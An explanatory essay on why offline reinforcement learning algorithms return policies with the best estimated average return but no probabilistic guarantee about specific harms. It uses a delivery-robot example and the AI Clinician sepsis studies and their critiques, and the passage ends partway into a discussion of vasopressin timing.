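# Why offline reinforcement learning returns policies without safety guarantees

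## What does an offline reinforcement learning algorithm take in, and what does it return?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the circumstances of the next. A designer scores outcomes with numbers called rewards, and an algorithm looks for a decision rule that collects as much reward as possible over time. The algorithm usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead takes in a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, and returns a decision rule computed from that data alone.

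Researchers have proposed offline reinforcement learning for medicine, driving, robotics and education, where records may be plentiful and experiments expensive or dangerous. Most of its algorithms return the rule with the highest estimated average reward. They return no information about how often that rule will cause a particular harm, such as a collision or a dangerous drop in a patient's blood sugar.

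### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

Suppose a company runs a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. Its software picks a movement at every time step. The *state* is everything the software takes into account at that moment: position, battery charge and distance to the nearest pedestrian. The *action* is the movement it picks, such as waiting, creeping or driving at full speed. Each action is followed by a *reward*. The company might award 10 points for a delivered parcel and subtract 1 for every step and 50 for bumping into somebody. An *episode* is one delivery run, from depot to door.

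A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives for each state the action to take, or the probability of each action. To compare policies we need a score for a whole episode, and that score is the *return*: the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a very short run with rewards −1, −1 and 10 has a discounted return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The same policy will produce different returns on different days, because pedestrians and traffic differ. Its *expected return* is the average over all the episodes it could produce:

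J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The formal setting is the *Markov decision process*. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six items: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. This is an idealisation for a robot whose camera cannot see behind a parked van. A partially observed version of the definition covers such cases, but most of the theory uses the simpler one. In the standard discounted version, with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy has the highest expected return from every starting state at once, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic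 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. "The best policy" is therefore well defined, where "best" refers only to expected return.

### Learning from records instead of trials

In online reinforcement learning, a robot learning to drive repeatedly drives, observes what happens and updates its policy. Its early policies are bad, so it hits some pedestrians before it learns to avoid them. In health care, online learning would mean treating patients with a partially trained policy, which Levine and colleagues consider out of the question. Chi and colleagues list clinical trials and autonomous systems among the applications where collecting data can be expensive, slow or high-stakes.

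The offline alternative starts from records. Say that human operators steered the robot by remote control for a year. The *behaviour policy*, written π_β, is whatever rule produced their decisions, and it need not exist in writing or be the same from one operator to the next. The *dataset* D is a long list of records, each with four entries: a state s, the action a that the operator took, the reward r, and the next state s′. The list stays as it is during training, and the finished policy meets the real world only at deployment. (The broader term "off-policy" covers any algorithm that can learn from another policy's data. Many off-policy algorithms still go on collecting new data as they learn.)

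Learning from records makes training safe, but the danger remains when the new policy is first deployed. That policy has to differ somewhere from the operators' policy, or there would be no point in computing it. The algorithm must therefore estimate what would happen after decisions nobody made, using data about the decisions the operators did make.

### Q-learning on a fixed dataset

Q-learning is one of the standard algorithms, and it will run on a fixed dataset if we simply switch off the collection of new data. It estimates a function Q(s, a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In modern versions a neural network computes Q. The procedure goes like this:

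1. Start with a network whose estimates are arbitrary.
2. Draw a record (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
3. Compute a target: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state.
4. Adjust the network so that Q(s, a) moves towards the target.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The policy is then: in each state, take the action with the highest Q.

The problem arises in step 3, because the maximum runs over *every* action, including those that no operator ever took in that state. For example, the robot might be at a kerb with a pedestrian close by, where the operators always waited or crept forward. The network estimates 6 for waiting, 5 for creeping and 9 for full speed. No record shows full speed at this kerb, so the network has extrapolated the 9, perhaps from empty stretches of pavement where full speed works well. The true value might be −30.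 Step 3 still picks the 9, so a record that leads to this kerb with reward −1 gets the target −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, whereas the best action the operators used would have given 4.4. The state *before* the kerb is then overvalued too, and on the next pass so is the state before that.

The errors don't cancel out, because the maximum selects unrecorded actions that the network overrates, while underestimates have little effect. In online learning, the robot tries full speed at the kerb, receives −50, and the new record lowers the estimate. Offline, the robot never gets that record, and Levine and colleagues point out that the errors build up with each iteration of training.

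This happens in practice too. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a simulated running robot and soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a separate policy network against its Q estimates. The return rose at first, then fell sharply as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports benchmark scores for the same kind of robot. On records from an expert policy, soft actor-critic got a normalised score of −1.9, while plain imitation of the recorded actions got 107.0.

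A different problem appears only at deployment, when the new policy acts differently, reaches different states, and may have little data to guide its decisions there. Levine and colleagues analyze a rather generous case, in which a policy learns from perfect action labels and errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because an early mistake takes the robot to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely. If someone may run the policy and label the states it actually visits, the bound grows only as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively.

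### The penalty in Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed a repair in 2020 that became a standard reference point. Conservative Q-Learning keeps the loop above and changes what the network minimises in step 4. Ordinary Q-learning minimises the squared distance between Q(s, a) and the target. The new loss has an extra term:

α · ( mean Q over the policy's actions − mean Q over the recorded actions ) + ½ · mean ( Q(s, a) − target )²

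All the means are over states in the dataset. The first part of the bracket lowers the estimates of actions that the policy currently favours, and the second part raises the estimates of actions that the operators took. The two effects cancel where these actions coincide, but only the first applies where the policy favours an action the operators never took. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that as α grows, recorded actions get higher average values than the policy's own choices, so the policy moves back towards the recorded actions.

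In one of the main variants, log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions, replaces the first mean. This is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so the downward push falls mostly on the action with the highest current estimate. At the kerb, with estimates of 6, 5 and 9, about 94% of it falls on full speed. If the operators waited half the time and crept the other half, the net push on both of those actions is upward. After enough updates, the estimate for full speed drops below the one for waiting, and the false 9 no longer inflates the estimates for earlier states.

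This is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with little data behind them. The theorems about it bound expected return. It often raised benchmark scores a great deal. On a simulated walking robot with records of mixed quality, Kumar and colleagues report a score of 98.7, against 1.9 for soft actor-critic and 11.3 for imitation. But on the Atari game Asterix, with a tenth of the available data, their method scored 156.3, below the 189.2 of an unpenalised method.

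These scores measure the reward collected and don't count harm separately. They also come from running the finished policies in simulators and games, where a fall has no real consequences. The penalty depends on how rare an action is in the data, not how dangerous it is, so if the operators habitually cut close to pedestrians, the upward push favors doing the same.

Other families of algorithm attack the same overrating differently, or avoid it:

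- Policy-constraint methods maximise estimated value while keeping the new policy within a set distance of the behaviour policy.
- Model-based methods fit a model of how states follow from actions, and then plan or train inside that model.
- Sequence models, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, places alongside offline learning, treat recorded episodes somewhat like sentences and learn to continue them, often towards a requested return.

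### What comes out

Each algorithm returns a policy, typically as the weights of a neural network. Algorithms that learn a Q function also provide an estimate of the policy's value, obtained by averaging the Q estimates over the starting states. This estimate is a single number, such as an expected return of 7.3, with no margin of error, and in plain Q-learning it is likely to be too high for the reasons above. Sequence models don't necessarily produce a value estimate.

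The output doesn't include a figure for collisions. A collision enters the calculation only as −50 points in a sum with everything else. These algorithms also always return a policy, which has the same format and looks equally complete whether the dataset holds ten deliveries or ten million.

### The missing statement

What would the company like to have next to the policy? Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, give the general form:

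Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the dataset. The letter a, which earlier stood for a single action, now stands for the learning algorithm, a function that takes a dataset and returns a policy, so a(D) is the policy the company gets. For a policy π, g(π) is its true level of harm minus the level the user tolerates. For the robot, g(π) could be the expected number of collisions per delivery under π, minus 0.001. A policy with 0.0007 collisions per delivery has g = −0.0003 and passes, while one with 0.004 has g = 0.003 and fails. Nobody knows g exactly for any policy, because nobody knows the true collision rate. The *failure probability* δ is the largest accepted chance that the algorithm returns a policy that fails. With δ = 0.05, the whole line is a *statistical guarantee* at the 95% level.

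Thomas and colleagues stress that D is the only source of randomness in this probability. If the operators' year happened a thousand times over, with different pedestrians, weather and moods, it would produce a thousand datasets, and the algorithm would turn them into a thousand policies. Under the guarantee, we should expect at least 950 of those policies to keep within one collision per thousand deliveries. The 95% doesn't describe how many deliveries go well, because g already averages over the chance in individual deliveries. A fleet that makes 20,000 deliveries a year at exactly the tolerated rate should still expect about 20 collisions, even though the guarantee holds.

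An algorithm generally can't guarantee safety with δ = 0, because data can mislead by chance. If the operators' own rate is one collision in 500 deliveries, a log of 1,000 independent deliveries will contain no collisions about 13.5% of the time, and no algorithm can distinguish that log from one produced by a policy that never causes collisions. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues wrote in a 2017 preprint of their work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, that undesirable behaviour can in general be ruled out only with high probability, not with certainty.

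A weaker guarantee bounds only the average harm across datasets. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a high-probability guarantee is more conservative, while a bound on the expected value is tighter on average but permits occasional violations. An algorithm can satisfy a bound on average harm while returning very harmful policies on a few datasets, if it returns harmless ones on many others.

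The guarantee covers whatever g measures. In their reinforcement learning example, Thomas and colleagues let the user mark each episode as harmful or not, so the user only has to recognise harm on seeing it. They define g as the new policy's frequency of harm minus the old policy's. If g is instead the shortfall in expected return relative to the behaviour policy, the same formula gives a guarantee about average reward but not about collisions.

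Q-learning has no input for any of this. It takes in D, γ and some network settings. Conservative Q-Learning adds α, which Kumar and colleagues tune automatically in some experiments and fix by hand in others. α controls how much the algorithm lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, and no engineer can convert it into collisions per thousand deliveries. Constrained versions of the problem do accept a collision budget, but a budget is not a probability statement about the returned policy.

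## Why does the best average return say nothing about a particular behaviour?

Suppose the delivery company has narrowed its choice to two policies, and knows exactly how each will behave, so there is nothing left to estimate. Policy A is slow and earns a return of 10 on every delivery. Policy B cuts corners. It earns 12 on 97% of deliveries, and the other 3% end in a crash and a return of −20. Their expected returns are:

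J(A) = 10

J(B) = 0.97 × 12 + 0.03 × (−20) = 11.04

B has the higher expected return, so it is the optimal policy, and an algorithm that returns it is working correctly. B will also crash about 600 times in a year of 20,000 deliveries. Nobody could work out that number from the average of 11.04, because a policy that earned 11.04 on every delivery would have the same average.

In practice the company has to estimate the average return, which makes things worse. Information about crashes can be lost in summing the rewards, averaging the returns, recording the data, and choosing among candidate policies. It helps to treat these problems separately because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

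### One sum for gains and harms

A crash lowers B's return by 32 points, from 12 to −20, while cutting corners earns it 2 points more than A on every run without a crash. B therefore has the higher average return as long as its crash rate is below 2/32, or 6.25%. That threshold follows from the reward numbers an engineer picked, and nobody at the company decided to accept it. If leaving the robot in the depot earns 0, B's way of driving has a higher average return than staying there as long as fewer than 37.5% of runs end in a crash.

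Nobody can tell from the total return that B trades more crashes for faster deliveries. The trade isn't wrong in itself, since every delivery service accepts some risk of collisions, and a company willing to accept one crash for every 15 faster deliveries should prefer B.

### The tail of the return

Averaging over episodes also loses information, however carefully the engineer chose the rewards. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) give the example of two breakfast robots with the same expected return. The first cooks the best breakfast ever on 85% of mornings and burns all the eggs on the other 15%. The second cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day.

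Two standard measures describe the bad end of a distribution. The *α-quantile* of the return is the smallest value z such that the return is z or lower with probability at least α. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. For A, both are 10 at every level. For B, the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 3% that crash and another 2% that go normally, so the CVaR at 5% is:

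(0.03 × (−20) + 0.02 × 12) / 0.05 = −7.2

| Measure of the return | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 11.04 |
| 5% quantile | 10 | 12 |
| 1% quantile | 10 | −20 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | −7.2 |
| CVaR at 1% | 10 | −20 |

The 5% quantile is misleading here. B crashes on only 3% of runs, so its 5% quantile is 12, which is better than A's. The 5% quantile marks where the worst 5% of runs begins and doesn't depend on how low the returns fall below that point. CVaR averages the returns across the worst runs, and A's CVaR is better than B's at every level below 48%.

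Even CVaR can fail to isolate the worst episodes. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case and tail metrics for safety-critical tasks, and defines CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above a quantile. This definition works when losses are continuously distributed, but B's returns take only two values. The 95% quantile of its loss is −12, and every episode has a loss of at least −12, so the formula averages all episodes and gives the plain mean.

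Flageat and colleagues recommend a different score, the expected return minus k times the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of a return from the median return. The user sets k higher when consistency matters more. They chose this measure of spread because outliers hardly affect it, but B's crashes are outliers. B's median return is 12 and 97% of its runs return exactly that, so its deviation is 0 and B beats A for every k. The standard deviation, which they also try in an appendix, works better on this example. It is about 5.5 for B, so A scores higher once k exceeds 0.19.

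None of these measures counts crashes. A policy that never crashes, but gets so badly stuck on 5% of its runs that it earns −7.2 on them, has the same 5% CVaR as B. So algorithms that maximise CVaR instead of the mean still use the return, not the frequency of a harm. The tail is also hard to estimate offline. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the error in an estimated return distribution shrinks unevenly across quantiles, even as the dataset grows without limit, with particular problems in the tails.

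### Crashes that nobody recorded

Suppose the records contain 100 independent deliveries by one unchanging policy, none of which ended in a crash. How high could that policy's crash rate be? If the rate is p, one delivery goes without a crash with probability 1 − p, and all 100 do with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

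(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A record of 100 deliveries without a crash is therefore still compatible with a crash rate of about 3%, which is B's rate. For n deliveries without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To lower the bound to one crash in a thousand deliveries, the company would need 2,995 deliveries without a crash, and 29,956 for one in ten thousand.

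If B itself made the 100 deliveries, there is a 4.8% chance that the log contains no crashes. The natural estimate of B's expected return is then 12 instead of 11.04, so the missing crashes also inflate the estimated mean.

The bound also covers only the policy that made the deliveries. A crash-free log from human operators bounds the operators' crash rate, but a new policy that drives differently could crash far more often. The log may also be a biased sample. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that in fields such as robotics and health care, only qualified people or policies collect the data, or somebody intervenes to prevent catastrophes. If a supervisor brakes just before every collision, the log will contain no collisions, however reckless the driving was.

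Li and colleagues draw the more hopeful conclusion from this that a policy trained on wrong rewards can still be safe. They trained policies for a simulated hopping robot on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the true rewards with the sign flipped. These policies often outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer than the alternatives did. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism, which favours policies that stay within the recorded states and actions over the long run. If all of those states and actions are safe, a policy that stays within them is safe too, whatever reward it was trained on.

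This is a good reason to expect some offline policies to behave better than their objective would suggest. However, Li and colleagues stress that it depends on the data being safe, and warn that a dataset's bias can also run against what the user wants. A clean log of 100 deliveries by B looks like safe data, but a pessimistic algorithm will still follow the risky shortcuts in it.

### The luckiest estimate wins

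Q-learning overrates unrecorded actions because it takes a maximum over uncertain estimates. The same thing happens when engineers train several policies and keep the one with the highest estimated return. Suppose ten candidates all have a true expected return of 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is too high unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

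The winner's estimate is too high by the largest of the ten errors. This error is below x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. Setting Φ(x)¹⁰ to one half gives Φ(x) = 0.933 and a median of x ≈ 1.5. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54. The company will therefore expect a return of about 11.5 and get 10. With 100 candidates, the average excess rises to 2.5.

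*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for decision analysis in general. In its example, quoted on the online topic page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some miscalculated figures, but the expected disappointment still shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

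This problem is worse when crashes are rare. If ten policies all behave exactly like B and each is tested on 30 deliveries, each has about a 40% chance of finishing without a crash, so there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does. A policy with no crashes in its test has the highest average, so the company picks it. It will still crash on 3% of its later runs, like the other nine.

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with policies trained on data from a simulated hopping robot. One cluster, which the paper calls distractor policies, had mediocre average returns but higher maximum returns than policies that were consistently better. In a simulated selection procedure that tried each policy once, the chance of preferring a distractor rose as the trials proceeded. The same can happen with a version of B that crashes on 10% of its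 runs. Its expected return is 8.8, compared with 10 for A, but it beats A 90% of the time when each is tried once.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the bias in evaluation by choosing the policy on one set of records and then reweighting the outcomes in another. But *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that if the evaluation relies on a predictive model, the bias persists even when the optimisation uses a different model, trained on separate data. This could happen, for example, if both models overrate full speed at the kerb because neither dataset contains a record that contradicts them.

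### Would a larger penalty solve the problem?

Lowering the return of a run with a crash far enough below −20 solves the problem when both policies are fully known and are the only two choices. If that return is −L, B beats A when B's crash rate is below 2/(12 + L). To accept at most one crash per thousand runs, the company needs 12 + L = 2,000, so L = 1,988. B's expected return then drops to −48, and A wins easily.

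The penalty works less well when there are other policies to choose from, because a policy can make up for more crashes by earning more reward. A third policy that earns 14 on a clean run would beat A at any crash rate up to about 0.2%, twice what the company had in mind. To choose L correctly, the company would have to know how much reward the available policies can gain by taking risks, which is part of what it's running the algorithm to find out. It also has to allow for discounting. With γ = 0.9, an event at step 50 counts for about half a percent of its full value, so a penalty of 1,988 points shrinks to about 10.

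A larger penalty ties the mean more closely to the crash rate, but the mean still doesn't determine that rate. With L = 1,988, an expected return of 9 could come from a slow policy that never crashes, or from a fast one that crashes on 0.15% of its runs and earns 12 on the rest.

The larger penalty does not correct for crashes missing from the log. After 100 runs without a crash, the estimate for B is 12 whether the penalty for a crash is 20 points or 20 million. The larger penalty also makes the selection problem worse. In a log of 100 runs, one crash more or less now shifts the estimated mean by 20 points, up from 0.32. Chance differences in the number of recorded crashes therefore far outweigh the 2 points that separate fast driving from slow driving.

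How do people choose these penalties in practice? Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test much like the depot comparison above. They take three outcomes (a crash, staying parked and a successful trip) and calculate the crash risk at which the reward function is indifferent between setting off and staying parked. A designer can then compare that risk with one that people would accept. Knox and colleagues looked closely at ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving, nine of which allowed the calculation:

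- Seven of the nine reward functions preferred a trip that ends in a crash halfway to staying parked.
- None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of them was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)
- All eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.

The papers are from 2021 or earlier, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes collision penalties that designers set by hand. Some designs increase the penalty with the speed of the collision, which gives some basis for its size. According to the review, no existing safety standard defines safety in a form that a reward designer could use.

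Users can instead define the harm separately from the reward. UMass' *AI Safety*, a website about the work of Thomas and colleagues, gives the example of an insulin pump. A medical researcher may know only that dangerously low blood sugar must not become more frequent. To express this as a penalty in the reward, she would have to decide how much *high* blood sugar is as bad as one dangerous low. Thomas and colleagues let users mark harmful episodes, so she doesn't have to make that decision. Recorded harms are still rare, and the selected policy may still look safe by chance, but a statistical bound can now be applied to the frequency of harm.

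### What benchmark tables report

Researchers mostly compare offline algorithms by average return. D4RL, the most widely used collection of benchmark datasets, puts the averages on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

Scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. If a random policy earned 0 per delivery and an expert earned 12, A would score 83.3 and B would score 92.0. An algorithm that produced B would rank first in the table, and making it drive more carefully would lower its score.

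The variation reported in recent papers is usually between training runs with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random parts of the computation. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) averages over five seeds, with 50 test episodes per task. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four seeds and 10 episodes. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, and on the standard benchmarks every seed uses the same dataset. This kind of spread reflects chance in training and testing, but not chance in the data, which is what the failure probability δ refers to.

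The average return also hides the crashes. If five copies of B were each tested on 50 episodes, a table would typically show a result like 92 ± 6. That would not look unusual. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) reports results ranging from 98.0 ± 2.0 to 75.3 ± 32.2.

Worst-case results are harder to find. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) lists four metrics, including the *maximum* return but not the minimum. *B3C* (2025), on offline learning with several agents, is an exception and compares results from the worst of five seeds. This shows how badly a training run can turn out, but not how badly a single episode can. These few papers aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that reporting averages is still normal.

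Some of the more careful statistics reveal even less about failures than a plain average does. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten algorithms on 114 datasets. One of its two main measures is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores before averaging. This stops a few extreme results from distorting a ranking, but it also means that how badly an algorithm fails on its worst quarter of datasets has no effect on the figure. The other measure, the average shortfall from expert performance, includes those failures. Both are calculated from average returns, so neither shows a rare bad episode.

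Omi and colleagues also found that the winning algorithm depends on the choice of datasets. When they randomly selected 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, a normal number for a published comparison, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first roughly 20–25% of the time. Conservative Q-Learning came last overall in continuous control but third on Atari games. A company that picks its algorithm from such a comparison is again picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

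Another problem with the published scores, as Jackson and colleagues point out, is that many researchers tune their algorithms by running candidate policies in the test environment, often without documenting how much they do this. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but to do the same, the delivery company would have to send untested robots out among pedestrians.

Individual episodes are easy to examine. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) ran trained policies for 10 episodes each and compared the worst episode with the average. The gap was typically small for policies trained online. All the offline algorithms they tested, including their own, produced policies whose returns varied greatly between episodes. They concluded that a policy with a reasonable average may still do badly on some episodes, and they questioned reporting only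 the mean. Their check would catch frequent failures, but 10 episodes are too few for a policy like B, which would complete all 10 without a crash 74% of the time.

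## Where has the missing assurance mattered in practice?

The most detailed examples come from medicine, especially the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors keep a patient's blood pressure up mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The traditional approach, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, die in hospital.

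Offline reinforcement learning looks like a good fit for this problem because hospitals hold records of many thousands of patients, and doctors' habits vary enough that the records contain many different treatments.

### How intensive-care records become a decision problem

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a system called the AI Clinician. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston, in five steps:

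1. They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each block has 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar conditions. Each group is a state.
3. The action is the amount of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a block. Each has five levels, from none to the top quarter of doses, which makes 25 combinations.
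4. Each patient who was alive after 90 days brought a reward of +100 at the end of the episode, and each patient who died brought −100. There were no other rewards, and the discount factor γ was 0.99.
5. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and turned the counts into probabilities. An algorithm then computed the policy with the highest expected return in this model.

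The expected return is unusually easy to interpret here. If a fraction m of patients dies, the average reward before discounting is 100(1 − m) − 100m, or 100 − 200m. Maximising it therefore means minimising deaths, and the policy can't make up for deaths by being faster or cheaper, as the delivery robot could make up for crashes. But death is the only harm the researchers defined, so hours of dangerously low blood pressure don't affect the reward unless they change who survives.

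### The claim of 2018

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy from different clusterings. They kept the one whose return had the highest 95% lower confidence bound on the fifth of the Boston records they had set aside. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals.

The doctors in those hospitals had never seen the policy, so the test required *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. The researchers used a form of *importance sampling*, which gives a recorded patient more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to choose the treatments that patient received.

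The policy's estimated return was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

Wighton, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, told the public that the system had learnt the best strategy from the records of about 100,000 patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later cited an estimate that systems of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that the system would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials, meaning trials that follow patients from the moment doctors start to use it.

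They wrote that, within the accepted risk, their policy was "guaranteed" to have a higher value than the doctors' once they had built a few models. The guarantee covers average return, so it concerns deaths and no other harm. It is also weaker than it sounds. They computed the bounds by bootstrapping, which means resampling the recorded patients many times, and they noted that such intervals may be biased. Choosing the best of 500 bounds favours those that are high by chance, although the test on other hospitals helps correct for that. When they re-estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

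The estimate of 84.5 also looks too high. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%. A full 72-hour record has 18 steps, so discounting multiplies the final reward by 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. If every record were that long, the doctors' return should be about 0.843 × (100 − 200 × 0.164) = 56.6, close to the reported 56.9. The highest possible return, with no deaths at all, would be 84.3. Shorter records are discounted less, so a return of 84.5 is possible with a few deaths, but it still implies that nearly every patient would survive. More plausibly, the estimate depended heavily on a few patients who happened to live.

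### What the critics found

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original study's 500 models, a "zero drug" policy that never gives fluid or vasopressor had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. It seems unlikely that patients with sepsis would do better on average with neither treatment, so Jeter and colleagues suspected a flaw in the model or the evaluation.

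One group tried to reproduce an offline reinforcement learning method for treating patients with fluids and vasopressors. They asked for the original code in October 2018, still didn't have it several months later, and rebuilt the method themselves. They used 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had all received both treatments, and divided the data into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, while the cohort's 40% mortality corresponds to a value of roughly 15 to 20. But when they plotted the policy's recommendations for an individual patient, it recommended no treatment between hours 20 and 35, even though the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of that time.

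A policy like this can score so well partly because of how the evaluation weights patients. Komorowski and colleagues assumed that their policy takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the 24 others the remaining 1%. If the 24 share that 1% equally, a patient's weight becomes about 2,400 times smaller when the doctor departs from the recommendation once, other things being equal. When very sick patients die despite heavy treatment, their deaths count fully in the doctors' score, but barely count in the policy's score if it recommends no drugs for patients in their condition. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die.

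Jeter and colleagues found two further problems in how the original study had set up the decisions:

- Vasopressors act almost at once. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives the drug and the pressure recovers, all within four hours, the block may show a normal pressure together with a vasopressor. An algorithm could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need the drug.
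- The reward contains nothing about blood pressure, so the algorithm gets no direct signal that a treatment has restored it.

The patients were sicker and the time steps different, so this was not a rerun of the original system. One patient's chart also can't establish how often the 2018 policy would have left low blood pressure untreated. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published more details about their framework the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

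Anyone with the policy and the records could count how often the policy recommends no vasopressor in blocks with a pressure below 65 mmHg, without estimating what would have happened under different treatment. The count would not establish whether the recommendation is wrong for a particular patient, but it would measure a behaviour that the estimated return leaves out.

The original study took one precaution against strange recommendations, which was to drop rarely observed transitions. Komorowski and colleagues described limiting the policy to known options as a sensible way to make the model safer. The rule does prevent Q-learning from overrating an action nobody took, but it helps much less against undertreatment, because doctors give no vasopressor most of the time.

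*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) lists three questions, based on these concerns, for readers to ask about such studies. Three of its seven authors had also worked on the AI Clinician.

The algorithm may not have all the information that influenced the doctors. For example, sicker patients may receive fluids earlier and still die more often because they were sicker to begin with. Without enough information about how sick they were, an algorithm will wrongly estimate that early fluids are harmful. This is called confounding, and it is harder to correct when doctors make many decisions in sequence.

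For one sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues found that a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen, because so few recorded treatments matched the policy. If the sample were 36 equally weighted patients and none of them suffered a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of that harm would still be about 8%.

A policy rewarded for reaching a blood pressure target might not behave as intended, because it could give excessive doses of vasopressor and cause long-term harm. Jeter and colleagues raise roughly the opposite complaint, about a reward that counts only survival. Both problems show how hard it is to find a single number that covers every harm.

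Gottesman and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from observational data will be most reliable for refining existing practice, rather than for discovering new treatments.

### Vasopressin timing in septic shock

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) is closer to that advice, because it deals with one decision about one drug. It studied when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Every hour, the policy chooses whether to start vasopressin. The reward combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, so it includes the short-term effects missing from the AI Clinician's reward.

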